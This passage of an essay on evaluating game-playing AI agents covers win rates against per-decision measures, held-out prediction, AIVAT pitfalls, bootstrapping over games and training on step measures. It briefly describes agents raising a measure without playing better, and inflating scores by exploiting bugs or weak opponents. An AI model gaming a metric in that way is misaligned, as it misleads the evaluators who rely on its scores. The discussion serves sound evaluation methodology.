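Researchers usually give the agent the goal of winning. In the GTO Wizard benchmark, for example, the prompt sets maximising expected winnings as the model's only objective. If a measure rewards something else, an agent can score lower because it followed the prompt.

Calculating a final score also requires no theory of good play. One of Guo and colleagues' measures for Four in a Row gives a higher score for opening moves near the centre, because central squares belong to more possible lines of four. Opening near the centre is generally good, but an agent that found a strong move near the edge would score lower for it. In scoreboard traps, even a game's own points can be a poor guide to who is ahead.

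Final scores are also harder than decision metrics to raise without playing well. An agent can avoid blunders by steering into simple positions, or raise its share of meaningful steps by walking in a large circle, but neither tactic will win many games against a competent opponent. An agent can still inflate its final score by exploiting a bug or a weak opponent.

Kingston and colleagues make the best argument for decision records. Poor decisions in poker still win some hands, so a win rate can't separate sound decisions from lucky ones. Kingston and colleagues call results won by bad play brittle. More games will average out the luck, but they won't show whether the agent would keep winning against a different opponent. A measure that scores each decision might show this, if it predicts results that the researchers haven't yet seen.

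### Does the measure predict new results?

To test whether a step measure adds information to the win rate, researchers can randomly split each agent's games into two halves. They then predict the second-half win rates twice, once from the first-half win rates alone and once from those win rates plus the step measure. Each prediction should come from a formula fitted to the other agents. If adding the step measure makes the predictions more accurate, the measure contains information that the win rate doesn't.

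The improvement could still be luck, especially with few agents. Researchers can check this by repeatedly shuffling the step measure among the agents and redoing the calculation each time. If the shuffled values often improve the predictions as much as the real ones, the improvement is not good evidence that the measure helps.

A step measure can help more when there are few games. With 20 games in each half, a first-half win rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 2,000 games, the error is about 1 point, which leaves little for a step measure to reduce.

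Using decision records to predict results against new opponents or on new levels is a stronger test than correlating them with scores from the same games. On the grid maps, for instance, agents that failed also had more time to make exploration errors, which weakens the correlation as evidence. GPT-5 mini made near-perfect Nim moves against a perfect opponent, but those moves didn't predict its losses to a random one.

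### Choosing a measure after seeing the results

If researchers try 20 useless, independent measures, the chance that at least one reaches the 5% significance threshold is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Guo and colleagues tried several measures that they left out of their main table, including the severity of blunders. If they chose which measures to put in the table by looking at the same games, the reported improvements may look more consistent than they are.

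Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed that even AIVAT can give impossible results when its value estimates are fitted to the hands being evaluated. They used 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played against professionals. Pluribus had lost chips overall, but AIVAT had shown that it played better than the professionals. Kim and Sandholm instead chose the value estimates that made the adjusted results for these hands vary least. All 14 players then appeared to win at least 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other fitted values, they could make Pluribus look like an almost certain winner or an almost certain loser.

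AIVAT's guarantee applies only if researchers fix the value estimates before they see the results, and the same precaution works for other measures. Researchers can choose a measure using one set of games, then test it on a separate set. They should report any later changes. Kingston and colleagues disclose that a correction they made to one calculation after their first results changed 6 of 120 scores in the main runs, and that they added the second temperature only after seeing results from the first.

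Deciding when to stop an experiment is a similar choice. A researcher who checks for significance ten times during an experiment and stops at the first positive result has about a 19% chance of finding a difference between two equal agents. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines AIVAT with statistical intervals that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops.

### Resampling whole games

Ten games with 50 decisions each give 500 decisions, but not 500 independent pieces of evidence. An agent that misreads the board early may keep making related errors for the rest of the game.

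Suppose an agent makes 2 errors in each of eight games and 17 in each of the other two. That is 50 errors in 500 decisions, an error rate of 10%. If the decisions were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points and the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 13%.

A *bootstrap* over whole games gives a more realistic interval. Researchers draw ten games at random from the ten they have, allowing repeats and keeping all the decisions from each game together. They calculate the error rate, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results. In this example, a sample may contain neither of the two bad games or several copies of them, and the interval runs from 4% to 19%. The standard error across games is 4 points, so the 500 decisions give only as much precision as about 56 independent ones.

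Researchers should group all games whose results are related and resample the groups. They should resample seeds if two agents played the same seeds, keeping both agents' games on each seed together, and resample positions if many games began from the same saved position.

Resampling can't make up for too few games. With only two runs, a bootstrap sample can contain the first run twice, the second run twice, or one of each, so only three different averages are possible.

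### Training agents on the measure

A measure that predicts wins among existing agents may no longer predict them once developers train agents to score well on it. Suppose that, among agents not trained on the measure, those with a blunder rate of 5% win 15 more games per 100 than those with a rate of 10%. If training cuts an agent's blunder rate from 10% to 5% but adds only 2 wins per 100 games, the agent has mostly learned to score better on the measure without playing much better.

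To test for this, researchers can train one copy of an agent on the step measure and another on the final score, then compare their results in complete games. Liu and colleagues did this in Freeciv, where the agent trained on the judge's estimates finished below the one trained on final scores. Keeping at least one step measure out of training helps researchers see whether play has improved in ways the reward didn't target.

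AIVAT is much safer to use as a training target. Burch and colleagues point out that because the method is unbiased, a player can't raise its expected score by changing its play to suit the estimates. An agent trained on luck-adjusted winnings can raise its expected score only by winning more chips on average, if the odds are correct and the developers fixed the value estimates in advance.
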